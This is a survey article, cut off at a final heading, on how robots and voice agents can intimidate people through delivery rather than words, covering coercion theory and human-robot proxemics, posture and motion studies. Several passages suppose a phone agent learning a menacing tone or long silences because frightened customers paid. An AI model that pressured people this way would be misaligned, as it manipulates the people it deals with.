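# Intimidation without threats in robots and voice AI

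## What it means to intimidate without a threat

A robot or a voice agent (software that talks with people aloud, often by phone) can frighten or pressure someone even when its words are harmless. The fear then comes from delivery, which is everything about an utterance or action except its words, such as distance, movement, posture, loudness, pitch and timing. Work on the subject is scattered across several fields. Roboticists study perceived safety, or how safe and comfortable a person feels near a robot. Phoneticians study what makes a voice sound menacing, and philosophers have argued for half a century over what separates a request from coercion.

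Suppose a wheeled hospital robot about as tall as an adult comes to fetch a patient for a scan and says "Please come with me now." It could roll up at walking pace, stop two metres away and to one side, speak at a normal volume and wait. Or it could drive fast and straight at the patient's chair, stop within arm's reach, between the patient and the door, and say the same words in a loud, flat voice.

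In the second, a phone agent calls about an unpaid bill and asks "Would you like to settle this today?" The calm version has an ordinary pitch, rises at the end and leaves room for an answer. The other version interrupts the customer's hello, uses a low, hard voice, stresses "today", and then leaves a long silence. The two versions of each sentence would have the same transcript, so a filter that checks only transcripts would pass all four.

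### Threat, intimidation, coercion, manipulation, persuasion

"Threat" has several meanings in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes two of them: announcing that harm is coming ("you'll pay for that"), and announcing harm that depends on what the hearer does next, in order to influence the hearer. Psychologists also use the word for a listener's impression. When listeners rate a voice as "threatening", they report how it strikes them, and the speaker may have threatened nobody. It is clearer to use "threat" only for the conditional announcement and "perceived threat" for the impression.

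| Term | Meaning | With the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Announcing that harm will follow unless the hearer does as asked | "Come with me or you lose your bed." |
| Intimidation | Causing fear or apprehension that puts pressure on a person's choice, whether or not anyone intended it | "Please come with me now", spoken loudly from arm's reach |
| Coercion | Getting someone to act by making refusal seem costly or dangerous; theorists dispute whether it requires a threat | The patient gets up because staying put seems dangerous |
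| Manipulation | Influence by trickery, or by pressure short of coercion | A drooping face and a sigh, until the patient feels guilty |
| Persuasion | Giving reasons and leaving the person to weigh them | "The scanner is free until three. The next slot is Thursday." |

The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the table suggests. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reproduces a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but is intimidated and agrees because refusing would be awkward and might harm the relationship. Faden, Beauchamp and King classed this as manipulation, somewhere between persuasion and coercion. It is about the closest case in the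 older literature to that of the hospital robot.

Other theories of manipulation classify the robot differently. Robert Noggle, who treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, holds that an emotion is faulty when it does not suit the situation, and terror of a machine that cannot hurt anyone would be such an emotion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition fits the robot badly, since a machine parked in front of the door is in plain sight. It may fit the phone agent rather well, because a customer can feel hurried by a voice without noticing which of its features cause that feeling.

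### Does coercion need a threat?

Most modern argument on this starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, also called "Coercion". In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
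4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

If A is "staying in the chair", the frightened patient's getting up meets the fifth condition. It also roughly meets the sixth, because the patient gets up partly to avoid whatever the robot might do. But the robot has made no claim about what happens to patients who stay, so the third condition fails, and the fourth can't be met because there is no such claim for the patient to believe. On Nozick's account, then, the robot has not coerced the patient, however frightened the patient is.

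One way around this is to treat the approach itself as the claim. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, notes that accounts in Nozick's line let the coercer communicate the proposal implicitly. For example, a man who asks for a wallet with his hand on a gun is implicitly threatening to shoot. It is harder to say what the robot's implicit claim would be, because the patient may have no idea what it will do if refused and may feel only that staying is unwise. The patient would then be afraid without having been given a proposition, which Nozick's third condition requires.

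The phone agent's case is different because its question has the form of an offer. Theorists usually distinguish threats from offers by asking whether refusal would leave the person worse off than some baseline. In Nozick's hard case, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does A. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual course of events, but a threat if it is what the slave is morally owed. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat. A customer who declines to settle today is in the same position as before the call, so the question is not a threat on either baseline. But the hard voice changes the customer's guess about what will happen if they refuse.

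Several philosophers judge coercion more by the pressure on the victim than by what the coercer announces. Joel Feinberg still described a coercer who threatens, but he measured coercion by how frightening and unwelcome the victim finds the prospect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the odd result that threatening a pat on the back coerces someone who has a dire fear of one. By the same reasoning, a robot that behaved impeccably might coerce a patient with a horror of machines. Harry Frankfurt's standard is much stricter. For him, a coercive threat arouses a desire so strong that it moves the victim whether or not the victim thinks complying is reasonable. Few others have required that much, and most uneasy patients would not meet his standard.

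*Coercion*, Kiener's entry in another philosophical encyclopedia, includes cases that involve no threat. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors inside shopping carts to make shoppers more conscious of their weight, and the philosopher Caloia argued that the shame this triggers in obese people could amount to coercion. Strong family expectations may also coerce someone deciding whether to donate a kidney. Prisoners may feel unable to refuse anything their guards ask, simply because they are in prison. The prisoner's case seems the most instructive for hospitals, where patients depend on the institution for nearly everything, perhaps including help from its machines.

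Anderson's own theory, the "enforcement" approach, suits delivery best. It defines coercion as using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. Anderson imagines a large man and a small, unarmed woman. They can deal with each other as equals as long as he gives her real assurance that he is not inclined to use his strength. Once he indicates, with or without words, that he is willing to use it, the difference in strength affects all their dealings. The theory also covers direct physical constraint, which Nozick left out, so a robot that blocks the only door comes close to coercion even before it speaks.

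A second reason to prefer "intimidation" as the working term is that it still applies when the frightened person doesn't comply. Nozick's fifth condition makes success part of the definition of coercion, and most later theorists agree, so if the patient is terrified but stays in the chair anyway, no coercion took place.

### Machines and intention

Anderson points out that both the enforcement approach and its rival treat coercion as an agent's intentional act, and Kiener reports that almost all theorists assume the coercer is a person or a group. Anderson's earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, distinguishes accounts that focus on how the coercee's situation changes from accounts that focus on the coercer. A machine can plainly change someone's situation, but it is much harder to say whether it can act as the coercer.

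One response is to define intention so that software can have it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer definitions for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, but they acknowledge that no definition of intention is generally accepted and that ascribing intent to artificial agents is contentious. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can give legal weight to what artificial agents do without granting them personhood or consciousness.

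Theorists of manipulation have examined the problem more closely because they had to account for recommendation algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes four options: drop the requirement of intent; keep it and conclude that machines do not manipulate; say that they manipulate in a looser sense; or locate the fault in a lack of concern for how the influence works, either in the system's operation or on the part of its designer. The last option is attractive for robots because a hospital or manufacturer can be held answerable even when nobody meant to scare anyone.

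Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* contains a test that is easier to apply, which is whether a behaviour is there because of its effect on people. The paper compares a passer-by whose looks happen to make a man want to go on a bender with an algorithm that serves people extremist videos. The passer-by doesn't look that way because of the man's reaction, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because doing so makes people watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. By this test, a hard tone of voice counts as intimidation if it survived training because frightened customers paid, while a whining motor in a robot's arm doesn't, even if it terrifies hospital patients.

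The definition of intimidation above does not depend on settling any of these questions. It follows the approach that Urakami and Seaborn (2022) take to robot communication generally in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*. They define a nonverbal cue from the receiver's side, as any stimulus to which a person assigns meaning, whether or not the sender intended it.

### From cue to choice

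Intimidation without a threat happens in four steps. First, the person notices a cue, such as the robot moving closer or the voice dropping. Second, they judge whether the machine is able and inclined to harm them. Third, they feel something, from mild unease to fright. Fourth, they choose what to do. The feeling may or may not affect that choice, and only experiments can show whether fear makes people comply. The process can stop at any step. Urakami and Seaborn stress that people interpret the same nonverbal cue differently. A patient who thinks the robot is rushing because the afternoon is busy may feel no more than irritation.

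Dominance is a judgement about whether a person or machine has the power to get its way. Perceived threat adds an expectation of harm. A big, brisk hospital porter can seem very dominant without worrying anyone. Research on first impressions treats dominance as a signal of the ability to do harm and trustworthiness as a signal of intent. Earlier ratings cited in *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* (Tompkinson, Mileva and colleagues, 2023) partly support this, since people who looked or sounded more threatening were also rated as more dominant and less trustworthy.

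In their own experiments, Tompkinson and colleagues mostly failed to separate judgments of threat from judgments of intent. They played simulated bomb-warning calls to 85 listeners, who rated each voice from 0 to 100 for threat and, separately, for intent to harm. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. A second experiment with 49 people added photographs of faces. Dominant faces raised both ratings, though they should have raised only the threat rating if dominance signals only ability, and the correlation rose to 0.97. People may well judge threat and intent separately in life, but a questionnaire will not easily detect this. The raters were also judging the calls as outsiders, much as a juror would, rather than as the targets of a threat.

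The listeners also disagreed widely. In random groups of twelve, the size of an English jury, the highest and lowest threat ratings for a recording differed by an average of 58 to 77 points, depending on the recording. Still, delivery alone can make a sentence sound more threatening. In an earlier experiment that Tompkinson and colleagues describe, listeners heard more threat in "I know where you live" when the speaker was trying to sound threatening than when the speaker was trying to sound harmless.

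The appraisal also explains how a physically safe robot can feel dangerous. Physical risk depends on mass, speed, force and how reliably the brakes work. The patient in the chair cannot see the brakes, so he or she has to judge from what is visible and from what similar things have done before. Anderson makes a related point that a bluffer is believed because others who resemble him did carry out their threats. Robots have little history of that kind, so people may rely instead on films or on their experience with machines such as forklifts.

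A phone agent cannot touch anyone, so the harm a customer fears from it is not physical. Anderson suggests that control over access to banking and credit may count as a newer form of coercive power, because losing that access can severely limit what a person can do. A customer who hears a harsh voice from a lender can therefore believe the caller is able to harm them without imagining violence.

### Where delivery is decided

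A robot's controller is the software that turns a goal and a stream of sensor readings into motion. Many times a second, it outputs a forward speed and turning rate for the wheels, or angles or forces for the joints. None of these numbers is labeled "polite" or "menacing". A planning program typically chooses the route by adding up penalties for time, distance and passing close to things, and an engineer sets the penalty for passing close to a person. If the engineer lowers that penalty, the same robot, with the same sentence to speak, will pass closer to the chair.

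Speech systems vary more in design. In a common design, one model writes the words and a second turns them into sound, predicting the pitch, length and loudness of each syllable. Newer models often produce audio directly, as a sequence of short codes that carry both words and tone, which a decoder converts into sound. A full-duplex voice agent, which listens and speaks at the same time, also controls from moment to moment whether it makes a sound or stays silent, so interrupting a customer is an output of the system just as a word is.

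Sometimes a machine's delivery is frightening by accident. Urakami and Seaborn give the example of motor noise, which becomes part of a robot's message and can disturb people even though no one intended it to communicate anything. They also note that listeners often take an emotionless synthetic voice for a lack of empathy. The flat tone of "Please come with me now" may be due only to a cheap speech engine.

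Some robots are designed to be intimidating. Urakami and Seaborn describe Knightscope's K5 security robot as sturdy and intimidating, and list it among robots whose makers considered how appearance affects behaviour.

A third source of intimidation is an instruction from whoever runs or uses the machine, even if they didn't ask it to frighten anyone. For example, a collections firm might tell its phone agent to "be firm and don't let them off the line", or a ward manager might raise the robot's top speed to clear a backlog of scans.

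Finally, a system can learn the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries many versions of a digital platform's interface and keeps whichever produces more of some target behaviour. Such an algorithm could easily settle on influences that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them. If the phone agent tries different voices and keeps whichever brings in more payments, it may likewise arrive at the low pitch and the long silence without anyone suggesting them.

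## Distance, speed and approach

The hospital robot's two approaches differ most obviously in where it stops. Proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and from machines, began with the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into four zones in the 1960s. Roboticists still use his distances, which Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) reproduce in *Making Appearances*.

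| Zone | Distance | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 0 to 0.45 m | Lovers and close friends |
| Personal | 0.45 to 1.20 m | Friends talking |
| Social | 1.20 to 3.60 m | People who aren't friends talking |
| Public | Beyond 3.60 m | A public speech |

Hall found that North Americans are disturbed when anyone but a close friend or relative comes within 45 cm, though such distances vary with culture, age and gender. The calm version of the hospital robot stops two metres away, about where a stranger would stand to talk. The other version stops within arm's reach, where only a friend or relative would usually stand.

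### Do Hall's zones apply to robots?

Hall's zones of interpersonal distance apply only loosely to robots. Joosse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Walters and colleagues asked people to walk up to a wheeled robot called PeopleBot. Sixty percent stopped in Hall's personal or social zone, but the other 40% went closer than most people would to a stranger. In a more interactive task with a PeopleBot, Hüttenrauch and colleagues found that nearly everyone was in the personal zone.

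Walking up to a robot is different from having one come up to you, so Joosse's team studied how people react when their space is invaded unannounced. The 85 participants stood searching a "Where's Waldo" poster for five characters, two of which the researchers had erased so that nobody could finish. After a minute, either a robot about 1.4 m tall or a person of the participant's own gender approached from the right and tried to enter the participant's intimate zone. Two coders rated videos of the reactions, including anxious looks, restlessness, smiles and steps away.

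People reacted more strongly to the person than to the robot, with average reactions of 11.3 and 9.7 on a combined scale from 3 to 15. The scale includes pleasant expressions as well as unpleasant ones, but negative emotional reactions alone were also stronger toward the person. People stepped away from both about equally.

Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a robot's bad manners as they would a small child's. They also suggest that the noise of the robot's motors warned people it was coming, while the human intruders wore flat shoes and approached quietly. The result differs from the team's published preliminary analysis, whose conclusions they now call premature, and they calculated that they needed 136 participants. The experiment is weak grounds for letting a hospital robot come closer than a nurse, since its robot wore an outfit designed to look non-threatening and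 didn't ask anyone to do anything.

Pooling all the studies gives only a rough average distance. For their meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to get some of the information by email or estimate it from the figures and text of the original articles, so any average depends partly on those estimates. It also combines distances measured from the robot's centre with distances measured from its nearest edge, and the two can differ by as much as the full width of Hall's intimate zone.

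How close a robot can comfortably pass depends on which side of the person it is on. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, had humanoid and non-humanoid robots pass people on different sides and at different distances. Comfort rose with distance, and people were less comfortable when the robot passed behind them than when it passed in front. A robot that keeps one metre from everyone would therefore unsettle some people more than others, depending on which way they were facing.

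### Time to contact

A distance in metres doesn't tell the patient how long there is to react. For that one needs the time to contact, the number of seconds before an approaching object would reach a person:

time to contact = distance ÷ closing speed

If the hospital robot is 1.2 m from the patient's chair, it is on the border between the personal and social zones in Hall's table, regardless of its speed or whether its arm is extended. But it would reach the chair in 3 seconds at 0.4 m/s and in 1.2 seconds at 1.0 m/s. If the slower robot holds an arm 0.4 m in front of its body, the hand has only 0.8 m left to travel and would arrive in 2 seconds.

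The closing speed includes the person's own movement. People walk at about 1.34 m/s on average, so if someone walks toward a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s, the two would close the same 1.2 m gap in about half a second, though the person can stop or step aside.

People seem to mind a robot's closeness rather little when it is standing still. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, seated 19 people opposite Ameca, a 1.87 m humanoid with a silicone face, for four three-minute chats about hobbies, travel and films. The average comfort rating was 8.3 out of 10 at 2.0 m, and 7.7, 7.7 and 7.6 at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 m. Distance had a statistically significant effect overall, but no two distances differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. Everyone also went from the farthest distance to the nearest, so growing familiarity with Ameca could have raised the later ratings,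 or boredom could have lowered them.

Kushina and colleagues also recorded eye movements to see whether a robot could detect discomfort without asking. Their best model relied most on minimum pupil size. It classified people as comfortable or not comfortable with an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1, which is too inaccurate for a robot to rely on.

*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence on timing for moving robots. Thirty-two volunteers walked toward an oncoming robot in a hallway 3.2 m wide and rated each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants take to be autonomous. Half met the robot at 1.4 m/s, about walking pace, and half at 2.8 m/s, a running pace. Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower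 speed and 3.56 at the higher.

Jafari and colleagues then compared six measurements of each encounter with the ratings, using a statistic called distance correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated.

| Measurement | Correlation with comfort | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest projected time to collision | 0.269 | Yes |
| Shortest distance | 0.219 | Yes |
| Robot's speed | 0.214 | Yes |
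| Distance at the moment of shortest time to collision | 0.196 | Yes |
| Sideways distance when passing | 0.167 | No |
| Sharpest curve in the robot's path | 0.107 | No |

Projected time to collision is time to contact for two moving bodies. It had the strongest of the six correlations with comfort, though not by much, and all six were modest. Comfort rose steeply with distance up to about half a metre and then levelled off, so Jafari and colleagues advise keeping robots at least that far from people.

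Jafari and colleagues also tried to predict which encounters people would find comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. A score combining all six measurements did best. People were comfortable in 78% of the encounters it marked as comfortable and in 49% of the others. A cut-off of 0.7 seconds to collision did worse than a cut-off of one metre, even though time had the stronger correlation. They attribute this to having picked the thresholds by hand. They tested the predictors on the same encounters they had used to build them, so accuracy on new encounters is probably lower. Most of the volunteers were also already familiar with mobile robots.

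The evidence on speed is mixed at the speeds a hospital robot would use. Butler and Agah found that people preferred approaches at 0.25 or 0.4 m/s to one at 1.0 m/s. Dautenhahn and colleagues had a robot slow from 0.4 to 0.25 m/s as it came near a seated person, and 60% of people thought the final speed was about right while the rest found it too slow. But in the poster experiment by Joosse and colleagues, people reacted no more strongly to a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s than to one approaching at 0.4 m/s. Perhaps they were absorbed in a puzzle and didn't watch the robot coming, or its louder motors at the higher speed gave them better warning. Speed probably matters most to someone who, like the patient in the chair, is watching the robot and doesn't know where it will stop.

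### An arm held forward

Many new robots have arms, so their hands can be much closer to a person than their bodies are. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) tested how much this matters to people. A Booster T1, a humanoid 1.18 m tall and weighing about 30 kg, walked straight at each of 41 seated participants from 3.5 m away at 0.4 m/s. Participants clicked a mouse to stop the robot when any closer would be uncomfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four fixed postures, with its hands between 0 and 45 cm in front of its chest. Each participant saw every posture in both a narrow room and a wide one, and rated their comfort from 1 to 7 after each approach.

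| Reach of the hands | Average stopping distance (narrow room / wide room) | Distance that 80% accepted | Comfort (narrow / wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm, arms down | 62 / 66 cm | 88 cm | 4.1 / 4.2 |
| 25 cm | 68 / 76 cm | 118 cm | 3.3 / 3.8 |
| 35 cm | 76 / 79 cm | 126 cm | 3.4 / 3.5 |
| 45 cm, arms straight out | 98 / 98 cm | 147 cm | 3.0 / 2.9 |

The 80% figures are the "CALM" (Configuration-Aware Limit Model) boundaries. For example, when the robot's arms were down, people let it come to 88 cm or nearer in about four out of five trials.

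Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, and say that their design can't show whether people were keeping away from the robot or only from its hands. Comparing the distances helps a little. Straight arms brought the hands 45 cm closer, but on average people stopped the robot only 31 to 36 cm sooner. They let the hands come slightly nearer than they had let the chest come, so the average person may have been reacting only to the robot's shape. The 80% boundary moved by 59 cm, more than the 45 cm reach, so the more cautious participants may have been allowing for what the robot could do with its arms.

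The distances in the table are also probably somewhat shorter than people wanted, because Gao and colleagues recorded where the robot came to rest. By then the person had decided to stop it and clicked, and the signal and brakes had taken effect. At 0.4 m/s, each half-second of delay brought the robot 20 cm closer.

For intimidation, the mouse matters more than the delay, because everyone in the experiment knew they could use it to stop the robot at any time. Even so, no posture scored much above the middle of the comfort scale. Gao and colleagues calculated that score by averaging five questions, only one of which was about whether the robot's posture felt intimidating. The others covered safety, intrusion, predictability and confinement. A patient who couldn't stop the robot might well be more uneasy at the same distance, but the experiment didn't test this.

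Gao and colleagues also calculated how a robot could use such boundaries. A robot that starts with its arms straight out and has to get within 1.10 m of someone could stop at 1.47 m, lower its arms, and then come the rest of the way without crossing the 80% boundary for either posture. The calculation leaves out how people would feel about seeing the arms move at that distance. Still, lowering the arms first seems an easy precaution for a robot that is about to say "Please come with me now".

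### Cutting in and giving way

A robot that makes a person wait can make a quite different impression from one that passes equally close but gives way. In *Toward understanding social cues and signals in human–robot interaction*, Fiore, Wiltshire and colleagues (2013) built a corridor 1.5 m wide and had 74 students walk down it toward an Ava, a wheeled robot without a face. Halfway along, the robot had to cross the student's path to turn into a side corridor. In six trials it slowed down and moved to the side until the student had passed, and in six others it sped up and cut the corner in front of the student.

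Afterwards the students rated the robot's apparent mood. On a scale from −1 (unpleasant) to +1 (pleasant), the robot that gave way averaged 0.10 and the one that cut in averaged −0.11. On a similar scale of arousal, they rated the robot that cut in as more worked up, at 0.29 compared with 0.13. The differences are small, but the robot had done nothing except drive.

The students also said they understood the robot that cut in slightly better than the polite one (3.87 out of 5 against 3.75), but that it seemed to understand and attend to them less (3.20 against 3.64). Over six encounters, the polite robot's rating for attention and understanding rose from 3.48 to 3.80, while the pushy robot's stayed at about 3.2. A robot can therefore be intimidating without being confusing, and it may intimidate people because they understand that it isn't going to stop.

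Fiore and colleagues asked students about the robot's mood but not their own, so the experiment can't show that anyone was afraid. The students may have found an angry-looking robot annoying rather than frightening. They were also undergraduates walking to a different destination from the robot's.

### Motion that reveals its goal

A common proposal for making robots less alarming is to have them move in ways that show what they are about to do. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of movement. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but may take a strange route. Predictable motion is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect, which usually means the efficient route. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

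Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot arm is reaching for the one on the right. The efficient path runs almost straight ahead, so for the first second or so the arm could be heading for either cup. A legible path swings out to the right at the start, which is slightly wasteful but rules out the cup on the left.

To produce such paths, the planner needs a model of what the observer will guess. In the model that Dragan and colleagues use, the observer assumes that the robot is being efficient and so favours whichever goal makes the movement so far look least wasteful:

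P(goal given the path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−extra cost)

A path's cost is half the integral of its squared velocity over time, which penalises long or hurried movements. The extra cost for a goal is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. The predictable planner minimises the path's cost. The legible planner maximises the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal, averaged over the movement with extra weight on the beginning.

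Eighteen people then filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person had to guess which one it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster with legible motion. They didn't finish the whole task significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at the robot to check their guess.

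Dragan and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with statements such as "I am confident the robot will not hit me as it is moving". Legible motion, which reveals the robot's goal sooner, scored the same as predictable motion, and functional motion scored lower than both. Some participants leaned away from the functional motion, and one said the robot had "tricked" them. Erratic movement therefore seems to make people less comfortable, but revealing the goal sooner may not make them more comfortable when the movement is already reasonably orderly.

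Other experiments have had different results. According to the survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), Lichtenthäler and colleagues found that legible motion made pedestrians feel safer, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites further work in which it improved comfort and trust. The results may differ because pedestrians have to worry about being hit, and knowing where a robot is going helps them tell whether it will hit them. The tea makers were never in the robot's way, and their main complaint about functional motion was that it was hard to work with. In a corridor, knowing which side the robot will pass on may be more useful than knowing its destination, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) treats the two as separate things for a robot to reveal.

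None of this helps much if the robot is heading for the person. A patient should be reassured when a robot's path makes it obvious that it is going to the linen cupboard, but may not be when it is obviously coming for them.

Sound can also reveal a robot's intentions. In a second experiment by Joosse and colleagues, one of two robots approached each of 80 people while playing a noise like a car engine. For some people the noise grew louder as the robot sped up and quieter as it slowed, and for others it stayed constant. The varying noise made the robots seem more likeable and more intelligent, but it had no significant effect on perceived safety, much as with the tea orders. The shorter robot seemed safer than the taller one.

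Joosse and colleagues found no detectable effect of gentle braking when they compared a robot that changed speed at 0.1 m/s² with one that did so at 1.35 m/s². From the top speed of 0.69 m/s, the gentle robot needs about 2.4 m to stop and the abrupt one about 18 cm. Participants may not have minded the difference because they knew that a robot was going to approach them, and because 0.69 m/s is only half of walking pace.

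### People who cannot move away

In most of these experiments, people could walk, step aside or press a button. The patient in the chair may be unable to do any of these, and the intimidating version of the robot has also parked in front of the door. Blocking the only exit comes close to coercion by itself on Anderson's account, so it would be useful to know how much it frightens people.

The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who compared a room 2.5 m wide with one 5 m wide, both 5 m long. People stopped the robot at about the same distance in each. But 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room. Comfort ratings were also slightly lower there, and pupils opened about a tenth wider, which can be a sign of arousal or closer attention. So people may let a robot come just as close in a tight space but like it less. A hospital that counted only how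 often patients stopped or avoided its robot would miss this.

A narrow room is different from a blocked exit. None of the studies described here, including the one by Gao's team, compared a robot standing between a person and the door with one standing the same distance away on the person's other side. Researchers have given little attention to context in general. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022) studied room size and mental workload because a literature review had found a gap in knowledge about such factors.

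There is little evidence on seated people, whom Dautenhahn, Gao and Kushina tested, and none on people lying in bed. In the studies by Gao, Kushina, Jafari, Joosse, Fiore and Dragan, the average age was between 19 and 29. None of those teams recruited hospital patients, who may be in pain, sedated, or unable to turn and see what is behind them. Neggers and colleagues found that people minded a passing robot most when it was behind them.

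Time to contact may also affect such patients differently. A standing person can use a spare second or two to step aside. If a patient needs ten seconds to get out of a chair, 3 seconds and 1.2 seconds are both too short, and the patient has to trust the robot to stop. Whether the robot slows down early might therefore matter a good deal to these patients, even though it made no difference to people who were standing.

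## Posture, size, gaze and style of movement

Two robots that stop at the same distance from a patient's chair can make quite different impressions because of their posture. Psychologists call a posture expansive when the body is at full height with the head up and the arms away from the sides, and constrictive when it is stooped with the arms tucked in. In people, expansive behaviour also includes a wide stance, sweeping gestures and direct eye contact. Decades of research have found that observers see people who behave this way as more confident and persuasive.

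Expansive posture is best known from "power posing", the claim that standing this way changes a person's own hormones and appetite for risk. Other researchers have mostly refuted the hormone claim. The effect on onlookers, which is the one that matters for a robot, is much less controversial.

People often treat machines the way they have learned to treat other people, a tendency psychologists call "computers are social actors". A robot with its hands on its hips should therefore look dominant, but whether it should also look threatening is less clear.

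### Power poses

Stein, Cimander and Appel, in *Power-posing robots*, measured both impressions using photographs of NAO, a small humanoid robot. In the expansive pictures, NAO looked straight at the viewer and either stood with its feet apart and hands on its hips or sat with its legs spread and hands behind its head. In the constrictive pictures, it held its arms together in front of its body, lowered its head and looked away. The real robot is 55 cm tall, but the researchers edited the pictures shown to about half of the 204 participants to make it look about 160 cm tall. Each person saw only one combination of posture and size, and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7.

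| Average rating | Small, expansive | Small, constrictive | Tall, expansive | Tall, constrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.05 | 2.16 | 3.12 | 1.87 |
| Competence | 3.99 | 3.33 | 4.35 | 3.28 |
| Threat | 2.62 | 2.43 | 2.47 | 2.46 |
| Eeriness | 3.31 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.12 |

The expansive posture made NAO seem considerably more dominant and more competent, but had no significant effect on threat or eeriness. Size had no significant effect on any measure. Even with its hands on its hips, NAO scored below the middle of the dominance scale.

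The expansive posture may have had a small effect on threat in this experiment. People who found the robot more dominant also tended to find it more threatening, with a correlation of 0.36. If dominance caused the sense of threat at the rate this correlation implies, the expansive posture should have raised the threat rating by about 0.2 points. The rating rose by about 0.1 points, and the answers varied too much to distinguish an effect of 0.2 from zero.

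The pictures may also have been reassuring. A robot lounging with its hands behind its head doesn't look ready to act, and the standing pictures showed it next to a group of happy people. Stein and colleagues add that participants in other studies often describe NAO as cute. The researchers expect that someone facing a real robot would think more about whether it could grab or hurt them.

### A robot dog that crouches

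In *Safe Spot*, Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues (2024) had people walk past a real Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm mounted on its body. To design its behaviour, the researchers acted out encounters in an imaginary hospital corridor, with one of them playing the robot. The resulting "dominant" Spot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised, while the "submissive" one crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both had a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s.

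Each of the 21 participants met the robot, Spot, 32 times, half of them head-on in a corridor 1.2 m wide and half where two paths crossed. On a five-point scale of perceived safety, the robot averaged 3.5 when crawling and 3.2 when trotting. Eleven people described the trotting robot more negatively than the crawling one. Four of them called it intimidating, three called it scary, and others called it "rude" or "arrogant". One participant worried about hitting Spot with their swinging arms when it was tall.

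None of this showed in how people walked. In the corridor they left about the same gap between themselves and the robot whichever posture it had. At the crossing they went first in 81.5% of trials, with no detectable difference between postures. The narrow corridor left little room to keep further away. The researchers had also told everyone not to collide with the robot "for your safety", which may have made people equally careful with both versions.

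One participant found the low posture familiar but potentially threatening, because it looked like an animal stalking prey and about to pounce. Only three of the 21 participants spoke more negatively of the low robot than of the tall one, and all three compared Spot with an animal. A low posture may look deferential in a humanoid but threatening in a robot that resembles a dog or cat, since those animals also get low before they attack.

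### Why posture mattered for Spot and not for NAO

Spot scored only 0.3 of a point better when it crouched, so the two results are closer than they first seem. Still, there are several reasons why posture might have affected people's sense of safety in one experiment but not the other.

The most obvious difference is that Spot was in the room and NAO was in a photograph. The robots also have different reputations. Many people know four-legged robots from coverage of police and military trials, whereas NAO looks like a toy even when enlarged.

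Each of Stein's participants saw NAO in only one kind of posture, whereas Hashimoto's saw Spot switch between postures many times. Seeing the postures change makes a small difference between them easier to notice, but it also makes it easier to guess what the experimenters are studying.

The studies also used different questions. Stein and colleagues asked about threat with statements such as "This robot is up to no good," but someone can feel unsafe beside a tall, trotting machine without suspecting it of bad intentions.

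Spot's gait and arm changed along with its height. One participant thought the low robot was slower and more cautious and would therefore detect them in time. This participant was judging how well the robot would avoid a collision, which may have had little to do with submissiveness. Separating these explanations would require changing a robot's height without changing its gait.

The evidence on size has similar problems. In one of the experiments by Joosse and colleagues, people felt safer with the shorter of two real robots, but the robots may have differed in more than height. Stein and colleagues point out that a proper test would need robots that are identical except for size, which are hard to find. Whether more people do what a taller robot asks is a separate question.

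### A humanoid that kneels

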